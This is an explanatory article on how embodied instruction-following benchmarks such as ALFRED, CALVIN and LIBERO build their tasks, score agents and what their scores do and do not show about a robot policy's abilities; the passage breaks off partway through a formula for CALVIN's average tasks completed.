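# Embodied instruction-following benchmarks such as ALFRED and CALVIN: what they measure and what they do not

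## What is an embodied instruction-following benchmark?

An embodied instruction-following benchmark is a standard test of how well a robot, usually a simulated one, follows instructions in ordinary language. The program that controls the robot receives an instruction, such as "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", along with camera images of the room. It has to carry out the instruction by moving the robot around and handling objects. A second program then checks whether the room is in the right state. Each attempt is called an episode. A benchmark fixes a set of episodes, often several hundred or a few thousand, and in the simplest case the score is the share that succeed.

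The program under test is an embodied agent, which means it perceives through cameras or other sensors and acts in a physical or simulated space. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with passive tasks such as classifying images, where each image is independent of the program's earlier outputs. An embodied agent's actions change what it perceives next. If it turns left, it sees a different wall, and if it slices a potato, the potato is no longer whole. Errors carry forward, so a mistake at the third step can cause a fifty-step task to fail.

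ALFRED and CALVIN are two such benchmarks. The potato instruction comes from *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), which sets household chores in simulated rooms. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2022) puts a simulated robot arm at a desk with coloured blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and two lights, and gives it up to five instructions in a row.

### The parts of a benchmark

The kitchen in the potato task exists in a simulator, a program that draws what the camera would see and works out what each action changes. ALFRED uses a simulator called AI2-THOR, where drawers open, microwaves heat and knives slice. Simulators are useful because every research group can start its agent in the same kitchen, with the same potato in the same place, as often as it likes. But a simulator can only produce effects that a programmer put in.

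Instructions vary in how much they leave the agent to work out. In *Vision-Language Navigation*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2021) distinguish goal-oriented instructions, which name an end result, from route-oriented ones, which describe the way there. "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" names only a result, so the agent has to work out that it needs a knife and a microwave. ALFRED also provides step-by-step instructions for each goal, so it has elements of both types, although Wu and colleagues list it as goal-oriented. The source of the instructions also matters. Paid online workers wrote ALFRED's after watching a video of each task, so the wording is varied, while other benchmarks generate theirs from templates.

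The agent usually sees the view from its own camera, sometimes with depth measurements, and a robot arm may also receive readings from its own joints. The agent gets no list of the objects in the room. A potato it needs may be behind it or inside a closed fridge, so finding it is part of the task.

The action interface, the set of commands the agent can issue, determines how much of the physical work the test covers. In ALFRED, the agent issues a command such as Pickup and marks the object in the image, and the simulator completes the action without the agent having to control a gripper. Deitke and colleagues describe this as an abstraction that lets researchers focus on high-level planning. In CALVIN, the agent steers the arm itself, sending new motion commands 30 times a second. Picking up an object may therefore involve very different work for the agent in each benchmark.

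Most benchmarks come with training data. For the potato task, the data are expert demonstrations, which record the camera image and the action at every step of a successful performance. A planning program with complete knowledge of the kitchen produced them. For robot arms, a person often produces the demonstrations by steering the robot by remote control. CALVIN supplies play data, recorded while people operated the arm freely with no assigned task.

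At the end of an episode comes the success check, which in a simulator can read the state of every object directly. For the potato, the condition is that some slice has become hot and lies on a counter top. Sa, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, write such a check as an indicator S, equal to 1 if the final state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. The success rate over N episodes is the average of these values:

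success rate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

With a physical robot there is no such state to read, and a human judge or a vision model may have to decide.

The last component is the test split, the episodes that developers keep out of training. Many benchmarks divide it into seen episodes, set in rooms that appear in the training data, and unseen episodes, set in new rooms. An agent that has only memorised where the microwave stands will do well in the seen kitchens but badly in the unseen ones.

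### Policies, imitation and grounding

An agent's policy is a learned function π that takes the current observation o and the instruction ℓ and returns the next action. Developers commonly train policies for these benchmarks by imitation learning, in which the policy learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. The simplest version is behavioural cloning. For a robot arm, whose actions are lists of numbers, it minimises the average of ‖π(o, ℓ) − a‖², the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's action a.

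Sa and colleagues describe a weakness of behavioural cloning in which a small error puts the agent in a situation that no demonstration covers, the policy errs again, and the errors compound. A gripper that comes down two centimetres to the left of a block may already be in such a situation. This matters when reading a score, because plain imitation will get further the more closely the test episodes resemble the demonstrations.

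Many recent policies start from a vision-language model (VLM), a general model that takes images and text and outputs text. Developers add a component that outputs motions and train the combination on robot data to produce a vision-language-action model (VLA). Sa and colleagues trace the approach to RT-2, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind. Developers hope that a model that already recognises potatoes from internet photographs can use its robot data to learn to pick them up.

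*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term vision-language-action model (VLA) only for models that generate control commands directly, not for those that only select from a set of ready-made skills. By that definition, a model that moves the arm in CALVIN is a VLA, but one that outputs "Pickup" in ALFRED is not.

Whatever its architecture, the agent has to connect words to things in the world, which researchers call grounding. Mees and colleagues give the example of "place the blue block inside the drawer". The agent must learn what a blue block and a drawer look like in its own sensor readings, then find a sequence of movements that puts the block in the drawer. In the potato instruction, the agent has to link "potato" to certain patches of the image, "hot" to a trip to the microwave, and "on the counter" to a surface where the slice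 can rest.

A success rate does not directly measure grounding. An agent might put the potato slice on the counter because it connected the words in the instruction to the objects in the kitchen, or because potatoes nearly always ended up on the counter in its training data.

### From navigation to manipulation

The first widely used tests of this type involved only walking. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Room-to-Room, the first benchmark for following written directions through real buildings that the agent had not seen. It uses existing panoramic photographs of 90 buildings and 21,567 sets of directions written by online workers, averaging 29 words each. In one set, the agent must go upstairs, past a piano and through an archway, then wait by some moose antlers. The agent moves between camera positions a little over two metres apart, and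 succeeds if it chooses to stop within three metres of the goal.

Navigation was a practical place to begin. Turning a sentence and a series of images into a series of moves resembles answering questions about pictures, which neural networks could already do fairly well, and Anderson and colleagues designed the dataset so that those methods would carry over. Success was easy to measure as a distance from the goal, and photographs were enough because nothing in the buildings had to move.

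Their results show why the split between seen and unseen places matters. A standard neural network reached the goal in 38.6% of episodes in buildings from its training data and 21.8% of episodes in new ones. An agent that turned in a random direction and took five steps forward managed about 16% in both. The network's advantage over this random agent was roughly three quarters smaller in new buildings. People following the same kind of directions succeeded in 86.4% of test-set episodes.

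ALFRED kept navigation and added objects that the agent can move and alter, so some mistakes can't be undone. An agent that takes a wrong turn can walk back, but one that has to put a clean apple in the refrigerator fails the episode if it slices the only apple in the kitchen. CALVIN dropped navigation and added continuous control of an arm with seven joints. Mees and colleagues call ALFRED the closest relative of their benchmark and say the main difference is that ALFRED's actions are predefined.

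### LIBERO

Much of the evidence about the weaknesses of such tests comes from LIBERO, a close relative of CALVIN. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study lifelong learning, in which an agent learns tasks one after another and loses access to the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks for a simulated arm, divided into four suites, and each task comes with a fixed instruction and 50 demonstrations by human operators. In LIBERO-Spatial, the arm always puts a bowl on a plate, but it must pick the right one of two identical bowls by its position. LIBERO-Object varies the object to pick up, LIBERO-Goal varies the goal while objects and layout stay the same, and LIBERO-100 mixes all of these.

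Recent papers use the benchmark more simply. *OASIS* (2026), for example, reports plain success rates on four suites named Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-Long, the last of which contains the ten longest-running tasks from LIBERO-100. Each suite has ten tasks, so at 50 episodes per task a full run takes 2,000 episodes, the number *DeepInsight II* (2026) reports for each model. LIBERO is now widely used. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 preprints with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

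### What a score is evidence of

A LIBERO score of 95% means that a policy succeeded in 1,900 of 2,000 specific episodes. Readers usually draw broader conclusions from it, such as that the policy follows instructions or handles objects well in general. Validity is the question of whether the score supports those conclusions. Jiang and colleagues argue that the field routinely treats success under one fixed set-up as evidence of general skill, and that this inference needs checking.

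Sampling error accounts for a small part of the gap. If a policy's true success rate is 95%, its score over 2,000 episodes will typically fall within about one percentage point of that rate. Running more episodes reduces this error, but not the much larger uncertainty about how well the policy would perform in other kitchens, with other wordings or on physical robots.

To test directly whether a benchmark predicts real-world performance, researchers would train competing policies on the same demonstrations, run them on a representative set of real-world tasks, and compare the resulting ranking with the benchmark's. Jiang and colleagues consider this impractical because nobody has agreed on such a set of tasks and retraining every policy would cost too much. Researchers mostly rely on indirect checks instead.

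One way to check a benchmark is to look for a shortcut, a way to score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Jiang and colleagues describe an early benchmark of questions about pictures. When a question began "Do you see a", a model could answer "yes" without looking at the picture and be right 87% of the time.

Liu and colleagues found something similar in their first experiments with LIBERO. On the ten long tasks, they replaced each instruction with a label such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in how well the agent learned. They suspected that the agent had used the encoded instructions only to tell the tasks apart, which any distinct label allows when each task has one fixed instruction.

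Jiang and colleagues hold that a score is evidence of an ability only if every policy that reaches it has the ability. This standard is strict, because a high score can still make it more likely that a policy is capable if capable policies reach it more often than incapable ones. A known shortcut to a high score weakens that evidence but doesn't show that any particular agent took it. Jiang and colleagues make the same point with a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answer key, where passing proves little but many of those who pass may drive well.

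The other common check is the perturbation test, which reruns a benchmark with one factor changed. For the potato task, a researcher might lower the camera by ten centimetres, move the potato to the other side of the sink, or ask for "a warm slice of potato on the worktop". LIBERO-Plus applies seven types of change to LIBERO, in 10,030 test instances. *DeepInsight II* uses LIBERO-Plus to test policies that have had no further training for the new conditions.

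A policy's score can fall for different reasons when the test conditions change. If the new conditions go beyond the training data, the fall may reflect weak generalisation. This counts against reading the score as a sign of broad ability, but it does not mean that the policy has adapted to the particular test. If the new conditions lie within the range of the training data and the score still falls, the official episodes were easier than that range as a whole. This is why Jiang and colleagues redrew the starting positions of CALVIN's blocks from the range used in training, whereas the official test keeps them fixed. A steady score can also be misread, because an agent that ignores its instructions will do equally well however they are worded.

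## How does ALFRED test an agent?

ALFRED's household chores take place in simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. Shridhar and colleagues used a program to set each chore and work out how to do it. People then watched the finished performance and wrote instructions that would lead to it.

### Generating the tasks

Each chore starts as five parameters, (t, s, o, r, m). The first, t, is one of seven task types, s is the room, o is the object the agent must handle, and r is the receptacle where the object should end up. In the simulator, a receptacle is anything that can hold something else, such as a drawer, a fridge or a counter top. The last parameter, m, is a movable container such as a mug, and only one task type uses it. For "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", t is Heat & Place, o is a potato slice, r is a counter top, and m is empty.

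| Task type | Example of a finished task |
|---|---|
| Pick & Place | A watch is in a drawer |
| Stack & Place | A spoon is in a mug, and the mug is on the dining table |
| Pick Two & Place | Two pencils are on a desk |
| Examine in Light | The agent is holding a book by a lamp that it has switched on |
| Clean & Place | A rinsed apple is in the fridge |
| Heat & Place | A hot potato slice is on a counter top |
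| Cool & Place | A chilled tomato is on a counter top |

When a task's object is a slice of something, the agent must first find a knife to cut it with, which makes the task longer. Slicing is not a separate task type.

The planning program that solved each chore worked from a description of every object's position and every action's effect. Shridhar and colleagues wrote this description in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation that lists what must be true before each action and what becomes true afterwards. For instance, slicing a potato requires a knife in the agent's hand and a potato within reach, and produces slices. If the goal is a hot potato slice on a counter top, the planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it.

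To heat a slice of potato, the agent might pick up a knife, slice the potato, put the knife down and pick up a slice. At the microwave, it would open the door, put the slice in, close the door, switch the microwave on and off, open the door, take the slice out and close the door again. It would then put the slice on the counter. This sequence takes 13 commands that act on objects, eight of them at the microwave, and the agent also has to walk between the stops.

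Shridhar and colleagues recorded three expert demonstrations for each of 2,685 combinations of parameters, changing where the agent and the objects started each time. The resulting 8,055 demonstrations average 50 actions each.

These demonstrations are efficient, but they don't show an agent how to search. The planner has the potato's location, so it goes straight to the fridge. An agent without that information may have to open several doors first. A policy that learns only by imitation therefore gets no practice at a skill it will need in any unfamiliar kitchen.

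### How people wrote the instructions

Shridhar and colleagues recruited the workers who described the videos through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to tell a "smart robot" how to do what the video showed. Coloured bars below the video marked where each sub-goal in the planner's solution, such as walking to the knife or heating the slice, began and ended. A worker wrote one instruction for each sub-goal and then one sentence for the overall goal.

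One of the resulting goals is "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker". The robot's six instructions are to go to the coffee maker, pick up the dirty mug, walk to the sink, wash the mug, carry it back and put it in the machine.

A directive is a goal together with its instructions. At least three workers wrote directives for each demonstration, and the dataset contains 25,743 in total. Other workers then read the three directives for a demonstration, without the video, and judged whether they all described the same actions. If a majority picked the same directive as the odd one out, Shridhar and colleagues discarded it and had someone write a new one. The rejected directives typically named the wrong object, such as an egg instead of a potato, or the wrong direction. This check works well when one writer makes a mistake, but less well when two of the three misread the video in the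 same way, because the correct directive then looks like the odd one out.

The success check uses the task's original parameters, not the instructions the workers wrote. If a worker asked for the slice to go "on the counter by the toaster", an agent could put it on any counter top and pass. If a worker wrote "egg" by mistake and the reviewers missed the error, an agent that fetched an egg would fail.

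ALFRED lets an agent use the step-by-step instructions as well as the goal, which reduces the planning it has to do. The potato goal names neither the knife nor the microwave, but the instructions usually mention both. They were written by a person who had watched the solution, so they give the agent the outline of a plan. Two agents with the same score may therefore have done different amounts of planning if one used the instructions and the other used only the goal.

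### Seen and unseen rooms

*AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) describes how 3D artists modelled the simulator's 120 rooms by hand from reference photographs. There are 30 of each of the four kinds. ALFRED uses 108 of the rooms for training, and the other 12 appear only in the unseen splits.

| Split | Directives | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 21,023 | 108 |
| Validation, seen | 820 | 88 |
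| Validation, unseen | 821 | 4 |
| Test, seen | 1,533 | 107 |
| Test, unseen | 1,529 | 8 |

Developers use the validation splits to compare versions of an agent while building it, and the test splits for the final score. Each directive counts as one episode.

The unseen splits have new rooms and some new object shapes and colours, but the chores still belong to the same seven types. A good unseen score is evidence that an agent can heat things in a kitchen it has never entered, but not that it could handle a new type of chore.

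The 1,529 episodes in the unseen test cover only about 510 different starting arrangements, in eight rooms, because each demonstration has about three directives. On average, each room accounts for about an eighth of the score, so an agent that cannot find its way around one kitchen could lose several percentage points for that reason alone.

### The agent's actions

At each step the agent receives a colour image from its own camera and chooses one of 13 actions. Five are for navigation: move ahead, rotate left, rotate right, look up and look down. Seven act on objects: pick up, put, open, close, toggle on, toggle off and slice. The last, Stop, ends the episode.

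For the seven object actions, the agent marks its target with a mask, a set of pixels in the current image. To put down a mug, it marks the receptacle where the mug should go. ALFRED's FAQ calls mask prediction an important part of the challenge, because agents in navigation tests never have to specify an object to interact with.

The mask does not have to be exact. Originally the simulator chose the object with the most pixels inside the mask. In March 2020, according to the change log for their code, Shridhar and colleagues switched to a measure called intersection over union (IoU). For a mask M and the set of pixels O that an object really occupies, it is

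IoU = (number of pixels in both M and O) / (number of pixels in M or O or both)

and the object with the highest value becomes the target. Suppose a mug covers 400 pixels and the counter behind it covers 20,000. An agent that wants the mug draws a sloppy mask of 1,000 pixels, which takes in the whole mug and 600 pixels of counter. Under the old rule the simulator would have picked the counter, by 600 pixels to 400. Under the new one, the mug's IoU is 400/1,000 = 0.4 and the counter's is 600/20,400, or about 0.03, so the simulator picks the mug. The change made the test more forgiving of rough outlines around small objects.

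An agent can mask an object perfectly and still be unable to interact with it, because the object must also be close enough and unobstructed. ALFRED uses version 2.1.0 of the simulator, for which the Allen Institute for AI's documentation gives a default maximum distance of 1.5 metres. A potato across the kitchen can be plainly visible in the image but out of reach, so the agent has to judge when it is close enough.

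An episode ends when the agent stops, or after 1,000 steps or ten failed actions, whichever comes first. The step limit is generous, at 20 times the length of an average demonstration, but the failure limit is much tighter. Walking into a table counts as a failed action, as does trying to open a microwave from too far away, so an agent that explores by bumping into furniture will reach the limit within a few metres. Shridhar and colleagues fix both limits on the evaluation server, so raising them in a local copy does not affect the server's results.

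### What the simulator does for the agent

Because the simulator completes each action, the agent never has to work out how to grasp an object, such as where to place fingers, how hard to squeeze or which side to approach from. *Interactive Physics*, the Allen Institute for AI's guide to the current version of the simulator, describes picked-up objects as teleporting into the agent's hand by default.

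To put a slice down, the agent similarly marks the counter, and the simulator finds a place for it. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *Receptacle Object Types*, this command places objects less accurately than full physics simulation would, but it gives the same result every time. With full physics, the slice might roll off the counter in one run and stay put in the next.

Changes to objects are equally simple. When the agent slices a potato, the simulator replaces it with slices in the same spot, and only resetting the room brings the whole potato back, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *Actionable Properties*. An object's temperature can only be hot, cold or room temperature. According to the institute's *Material Properties*, anything inside a running microwave becomes hot, and anything in the fridge becomes cold. A dirty mug becomes clean under running water, without scrubbing.

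Some steps do have to happen in order. The microwave will not start with its door open, and the door will not open while the microwave is running. An agent that does not close the door will therefore fail to heat the slice, even if it does everything else correctly.

ALFRED's scores therefore do not measure whether an agent could control an arm well enough to pick up a potato, and the interface leaves out other parts of real housework.

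### Scoring an episode

The main score is task success, which is 1 if the room meets every goal condition at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise. A goal condition is one fact that the task requires. The potato task has four:

1. A potato has been sliced.
2. A potato slice has become hot.
3. A potato slice is on a counter top.
4. The slice on the counter top is the one that became hot.

Goal-condition success gives partial credit by dividing the number of conditions met at the end of the episode by the number required. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, an agent slices the potato and puts a slice on the counter without heating it. It meets the first and third of the four conditions, so it scores 2/4 = 50% for goal conditions and 0 for task success.

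The fourth condition is needed because an agent could heat one slice, leave it in the microwave and put a cold slice on the counter. That would meet the first three conditions without doing the job. With the fourth condition, that agent gets 75% and fails the task.

ALFRED tasks have 2.55 goal conditions on average, so partial credit is coarse. An agent also gets no credit for progress that doesn't satisfy a condition. For example, an agent that finds a knife, carries it to a potato and then makes ten failed attempts to slice it scores 0%, the same as an agent that never moves.

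Both scores also have a path-weighted version, which takes account of how long the agent took:

p = s × L* / max(L*, L)

Here s is the original score, L* is the number of actions in the expert demonstration, and L is the number of actions the agent took. Suppose the demonstration for the potato task has 50 actions, and the agent that forgot to heat the slice took 100. Its path-weighted goal-condition score is 0.5 × 50/100 = 0.25. Because of the max in the denominator, an agent gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the expert.

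Path-weighted scoring is a severe standard for an agent in a new room, because it compares the agent's path with a demonstration made by a planner that already knew where everything was. An agent that sensibly opens three cupboards to find a mug will score lower than one that guesses correctly the first time. A low path-weighted score can therefore come from a reasonable search as well as from aimless wandering.

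ALFRED's checking appears to be reliable. According to its FAQ, developers who replay the expert's actions and masks from the training and validation data should get a success rate above 99%. The rare failures come from small random differences in how the simulator behaves. Almost every task is therefore possible within the rules, and the simulator counts correct solutions as successes.

### The leaderboard's rules

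Developers run their agents on the test episodes and record every action in a file. They then submit the file to ALFRED's leaderboard, where a server replays the actions in its own copy of the simulator and calculates the scores.

During the test, an agent may use only the colour images and the language, not extra information from the simulator such as depth measurements, true object outlines or the record of where each object is. The expanded edition of *AI2-THOR* (2017) says that access to this record would make most tasks easy to solve with a simple rule. Developers may use extra information during training. For example, they can teach a network to estimate distances by comparing its estimates with the simulator's true depths, as long as the finished agent makes its own estimates from colour images.

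The server cannot enforce most of this because it receives a list of actions, which doesn't show what the agent was looking at when it chose them. The leaderboard instead requires developers to state whether their agent used any additional sensor data during the test, and whether they used the links between each instruction and the matching stretch of the demonstration. They must also give a team name and an affiliation.

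Other rules protect the test set from overuse. Each team may submit once every seven days, and every submission becomes public. Without a limit, a team could submit hundreds of slightly different agents and keep the one that scored highest by chance. Shridhar and colleagues ask developers to do all their tuning on the validation splits and warn them against submitting repeatedly from different email accounts.

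### The first results

Shridhar and colleagues measured human performance on 100 directives drawn at random from the unseen test split. Five participants did 20 tasks each with a keyboard and mouse. They had the same actions and limits as the agents, and had time to get used to the simulator first. They completed 91% of the tasks.

Their path-weighted success rate was 85.8%. Dividing that by their 91% success rate shows that a successful attempt earned about 94% of full credit on average, so people were nearly as efficient as a planner that knew the whole room. Shridhar and colleagues conclude that the directives match the demonstrations well, and the result supports this, because people could hardly have succeeded so often with misleading instructions. The 91% is only a rough estimate of human ability. With 100 tasks, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about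 84% to 95%, and five people are too few to show how much individuals differ.

The first agents were neural networks that Shridhar and colleagues trained by imitation learning. One part of the network turned the camera image into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the words of the goal and instructions. At each step, a third part combined these with a memory of the episode so far, gave more weight to the words that seemed relevant, and produced an action and a mask. The version that did best in seen rooms also had progress monitors, which are extra outputs trained to estimate how far through the task the agent was and how many sub-goals it had completed.

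| | Task success, seen test rooms | Task success, unseen test rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0% | 0% |
| Network with progress monitors | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| People | not tested | 91% |

The unseen score of 0.4% is about six successes in 1,529 episodes. Some of the simpler networks reached 0.5%, one or two successes more. Differences that small are noise, so the unseen results from 2020 cannot show which of these designs was better. Shridhar and colleagues also trained versions without the language or without the images to see how much the networks relied on each.

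Scores are this low partly because the tasks are long. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each of 50 actions right, and any mistake made it fail the task, it would finish only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its tasks. At 90% per action, it would finish 0.5%. ALFRED is more lenient, since an agent can recover from a wrong turn, but the calculation shows how a network that usually chooses a sensible next action can still fail almost every task.

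By the partial-credit measure, the network with progress monitors met 9.4% of goal conditions in seen rooms and 7.0% in unseen ones. This was a drop of only a quarter, whereas its task success fell by nine tenths. In unseen rooms, it met an occasional condition but almost never all the conditions of one task.

Shridhar and colleagues tested sub-goals separately to find out where the networks went wrong. They replayed the expert's actions up to the start of a sub-goal and then let the network take over. On the validation splits, the path-weighted success rate for picking up an object was 32% in seen rooms and 21% in unseen ones. For heating and cooling, it was around 90% in both.

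Heating an object can be easier than picking one up, even though heating takes about eight commands and picking up takes one once the agent is in position. The heating commands are the same whatever the agent is holding, and Shridhar and colleagues point out that microwaves look much alike from one kitchen to the next, so a network can memorize the whole routine. To pick up a fork, it has to find that particular fork in the image, on a counter it may never have seen before.

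These results were far below human performance, and the organisers of the first ALFRED challenge invited other teams to narrow the gap. After 17 submissions, the winners, Van-Quang Nguyen and Takayuki Okatani of Tohoku University, had succeeded in 4.5% of episodes in unseen rooms, or about 69 of 1,529.

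## How does CALVIN test an agent?

A CALVIN agent has to handle objects itself, whereas ALFRED's simulator does this for its agents. To pick up a block, the CALVIN agent has to steer a robot arm over the block, lower the gripper, close it and lift, and it can fail at any step. Everything the agent needs is on or in one desk.

### The desk and the arm

The desk has a drawer, a cabinet with a sliding door, a button for a green light and a switch for a yellow light bulb. There are also three blocks, one red, one blue and one pink. Mees and colleagues kept the objects this simple because they expected controlling the arm to be difficult enough.

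The arm is a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a research robot with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The PyBullet physics engine simulates contact between the gripper and objects, so a block can slip or tip over. In the usual set-up, the policy outputs seven numbers 30 times a second: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one to open or close it.

A fixed camera shows the policy the whole desk, and a smaller one on the gripper shows what is in front of the fingers. The policy can also receive depth images, touch readings and the arm's position. Developers choose which of these inputs to use, so two policies with the same score may have had different information. *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions* (2024), for example, describes a policy that used only the fixed camera.

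The desk comes in four versions, called scenes A, B, C and D. Each has its own surface textures, and the positions of the door, drawer, button and switch differ between scenes. The desk, the arm and the fixed camera are in the same place in all four.

### Play data and its labels

Mees and colleagues asked three untrained people to operate the arm through a virtual-reality headset, for about six hours in each scene. The only guideline was to explore without dropping objects from the table, and the operators knew nothing about the later tests. This produced 24 hours of play data, or about 2.4 million steps.

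This kind of data often shows a person missing a grasp and trying again, which a clean demonstration leaves out. But it covers the tasks unevenly. A person can take a block out of the drawer only if one is already inside, so that task comes up less often than pushing a block.

A program then labelled some of the recording. It checked clips of 64 steps, about two seconds each, to see whether the arm completed one of CALVIN's 34 tasks. It rejected clips in which the arm had already completed the task in the first half, because each clip was meant to include the arm's approach to the object. The program gave each clip that passed one of the roughly 11 sentences that crowd workers had written for that task (389 sentences across all tasks). Jiang and colleagues point out that some clips still lack the approach. For example, a clip of a block being lifted may begin with the gripper already above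 the block.

Mees and colleagues say that they labelled only 1% of the data, to imitate a situation in which labels are scarce. The labelled clips cover much more than 1% of the recording, which would be about a quarter of an hour. *RoboTron-Mani* (2024) puts the 1% at about 24,000 clips, which would contain 1.5 million steps at 64 steps each. The 1% seems to refer to the possible starting points for a clip, and every recorded step is one. Clips can overlap, so they cover less of the recording than the 1.5 million total suggests, but labels are hardly scarce. *CounterAlign* (2026) gives an average of 41,800 steps of data per task, about six times as many as in LIBERO.

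Developers can therefore ignore the unlabelled play. *Chain of World* (2026) describes a policy that trains only on the labelled clips, and *GR-2* (2024) refers to CALVIN's data as "expert demonstrations". CALVIN was designed for learning from play, but used this way it is a fairly ordinary test of imitation learning, with around 700 examples per task.

### How the simulator recognises a task

Each task is a change in the state of the desk. The simulator compares the state at the start of an attempt with the state at the end, and the same comparison finds the clips to label in the play data. Mees and colleagues give these criteria:

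| Tasks | Number | Required change |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate a block left or right | 6 | It turns more than 60° without tipping more than 30° |
| Push a block left or right | 6 | It moves more than 10 cm and rests on a surface before and after |
| Move the sliding door left or right | 2 | It moves at least 12 cm |
| Open or close the drawer | 2 | It moves at least 10 cm |
| Lift a block from the table, drawer or cabinet | 9 | It rises at least 5 cm, or 3 cm in the cabinet, and the gripper was not touching it at the start |
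| Place a held block in the drawer or cabinet | 2 | The block is inside |
| Push a block into the drawer | 1 | It starts on the table and ends in the drawer |
| Stack or unstack blocks | 2 | A block is on top of another and free of the gripper, or is no longer on top |
| Turn the bulb or the green light on or off | 4 | The arm has moved the switch or pressed the button |

Only the start and end states count, so the arm's route between them mostly doesn't matter. An agent told to push the red block to the left would also pass if it picked the block up, carried it 11 cm to the left and put it down.

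The change log in the code repository of Mees, Hermann and colleagues lists changes to the pushing and lifting criteria, the starting states and the mix of tasks in the test. It also lists a "major bug" that attached wrong language labels to the training data for the multi-scene protocols. Scores from early versions of the code are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones.

### Training scenes and the test scene

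CALVIN has three protocols, and researchers usually run the test in scene D. In D→D, the policy trains on the six hours of play from scene D. In ABCD→D, it trains on all four scenes, so it has four times as much data but must handle four layouts. In ABC→D, it trains on the other three scenes and encounters D for the first time in the test.

ABC→D is nominally the hardest of these and the most often used. A policy must find a drawer that looks different and is in a different place from those in training. But it has already seen drawers of this kind, similar blocks, and the same camera angle. As with ALFRED's unseen rooms, the tasks are not new, so a good score is evidence that the policy can do familiar tasks in an unfamiliar layout.

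### Chains of five instructions

Mees and colleagues designed two tests. In the simpler one, the agent attempts each of the 34 tasks ten times, starting from the first state of a recorded demonstration. However, the arm's starting position can reveal the task. If the gripper is already next to the drawer handle, the instruction probably involves the drawer.

The main test removes this clue by moving the arm to a neutral position before it begins. It consists of 1,000 chains of five instructions. In one chain, the agent has to open the drawer, push a block into it, take the block out, stack it on another block and close the drawer. Mees and colleagues generated chains that were possible from a given starting state, then filtered out those that repeated a cycle of actions or included nearly the same instruction twice.

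According to *RoVer* (2025), the agent has 360 steps, or 12 seconds, to complete each instruction. This is more than five times the length of a labelled clip, so an agent that misses a block usually has time to try again. If it succeeds, it gets the next instruction, with the desk and the arm exactly as it left them. If it runs out of time, the chain ends and it can't attempt the remaining tasks.

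The test instructions don't appear in the training data, but each task seems to have only one. *VLA-Trace* (2026) lists a single instruction for each of the 34 tasks. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (2026) lists several training phrasings and one test phrasing for each of a handful of tasks. For the light bulb, one training phrasing is "move the light switch to turn on the light bulb", and the test phrasing is "use the switch to turn on the light bulb". The 5,000 instructions in the 1,000 chains repeat about 34 sentences, some of which are very close to sentences from training.

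Some published CALVIN results come from smaller tests, so they are not directly comparable to a score over 1,000 full chains. *RoVer* includes results from 250 chains for one of its policies. *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions* reports success on only the first task of each chain. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* uses six single tasks, none of which involves a block.

### Why this is a test of execution, not planning

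Each chain gives a CALVIN agent five short instructions, each naming one thing to do, in an order that is known to work. The agent never receives an overall goal, whereas an ALFRED agent may have to work out the steps from the goal alone. Mees and colleagues present the chains as a way to evaluate long-horizon planning, but most of that planning is already done for the agent.

In CALVIN, the agent doesn't have to notice steps missing from its instructions, such as opening a closed drawer before putting a block in it. The need for such steps should not arise, because Mees and colleagues excluded sequences such as closing the drawer and then placing something in it.

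The simulator also decides when each task is finished, so a CALVIN agent can keep trying until a new instruction arrives. A robot in someone's home would have to judge for itself whether a drawer was open far enough before moving on. In the evaluation that *RoboSeed* (2026) describes, the software also clears the policy's stored data between tasks, so the policy starts each instruction with no record of the last one.

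The test is still hard because the agent has to do five different tasks in a row, and only the first starts from a tidy, neutral position. Each later task starts from whatever the agent left behind, such as a block at an awkward angle or a gripper still next to the drawer handle. The chains test whether a policy can keep executing short instructions reliably as the desk changes.

### Calculating the score

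CALVIN's main score is average tasks completed (ATC), the mean number of instructions an agent completes per chain, from 0 to 5. Many papers call it average length. There are two equivalent ways to calculate it. One is to count the completed tasks in every chain and take the average. The other, which *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) sets out, starts from the share of chains in which the agent completed at least k tasks, here written s_k, and adds these shares up:

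ATC = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅

The results in *RoboSeed* show why this works. Out of 1,000 chains, the policy completed at least one task in 889, at least two in 798, at least three in 721, at least four in 646 and all five in 571. A chain with exactly three completed tasks is included in the first three counts, so it adds three to the sum of all five. That sum is 3,625, and dividing it by 1,000 gives an ATC of 3.625.

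The policy succeeded in 89.4% of the tasks it attempted. Dividing the ATC by five gives a lower figure, 72.5%, because it also counts tasks the policy never attempted. Each failure cancelled the rest of its chain, so the policy attempted only 4,054 of the 5,000 tasks.

The first CALVIN baseline, from 2022, had success rates of 48.9%, 12.9%, 2.6%, 0.5% and 0.08% at the five chain lengths. Its ATC was

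0.489 + 0.129 + 0.026 + 0.005 + 0.0008 ≈ 0.65

Three quarters of this came from the first task alone. (The last figure is less than one chain in 1,000, so it must be an average over several runs or come from a larger set of chains.)

To see what a high ATC requires, suppose that an agent has the same probability p of completing every task it attempts, whatever happened earlier. It then completes at least k tasks with probability pᵏ, so

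ATC = p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵

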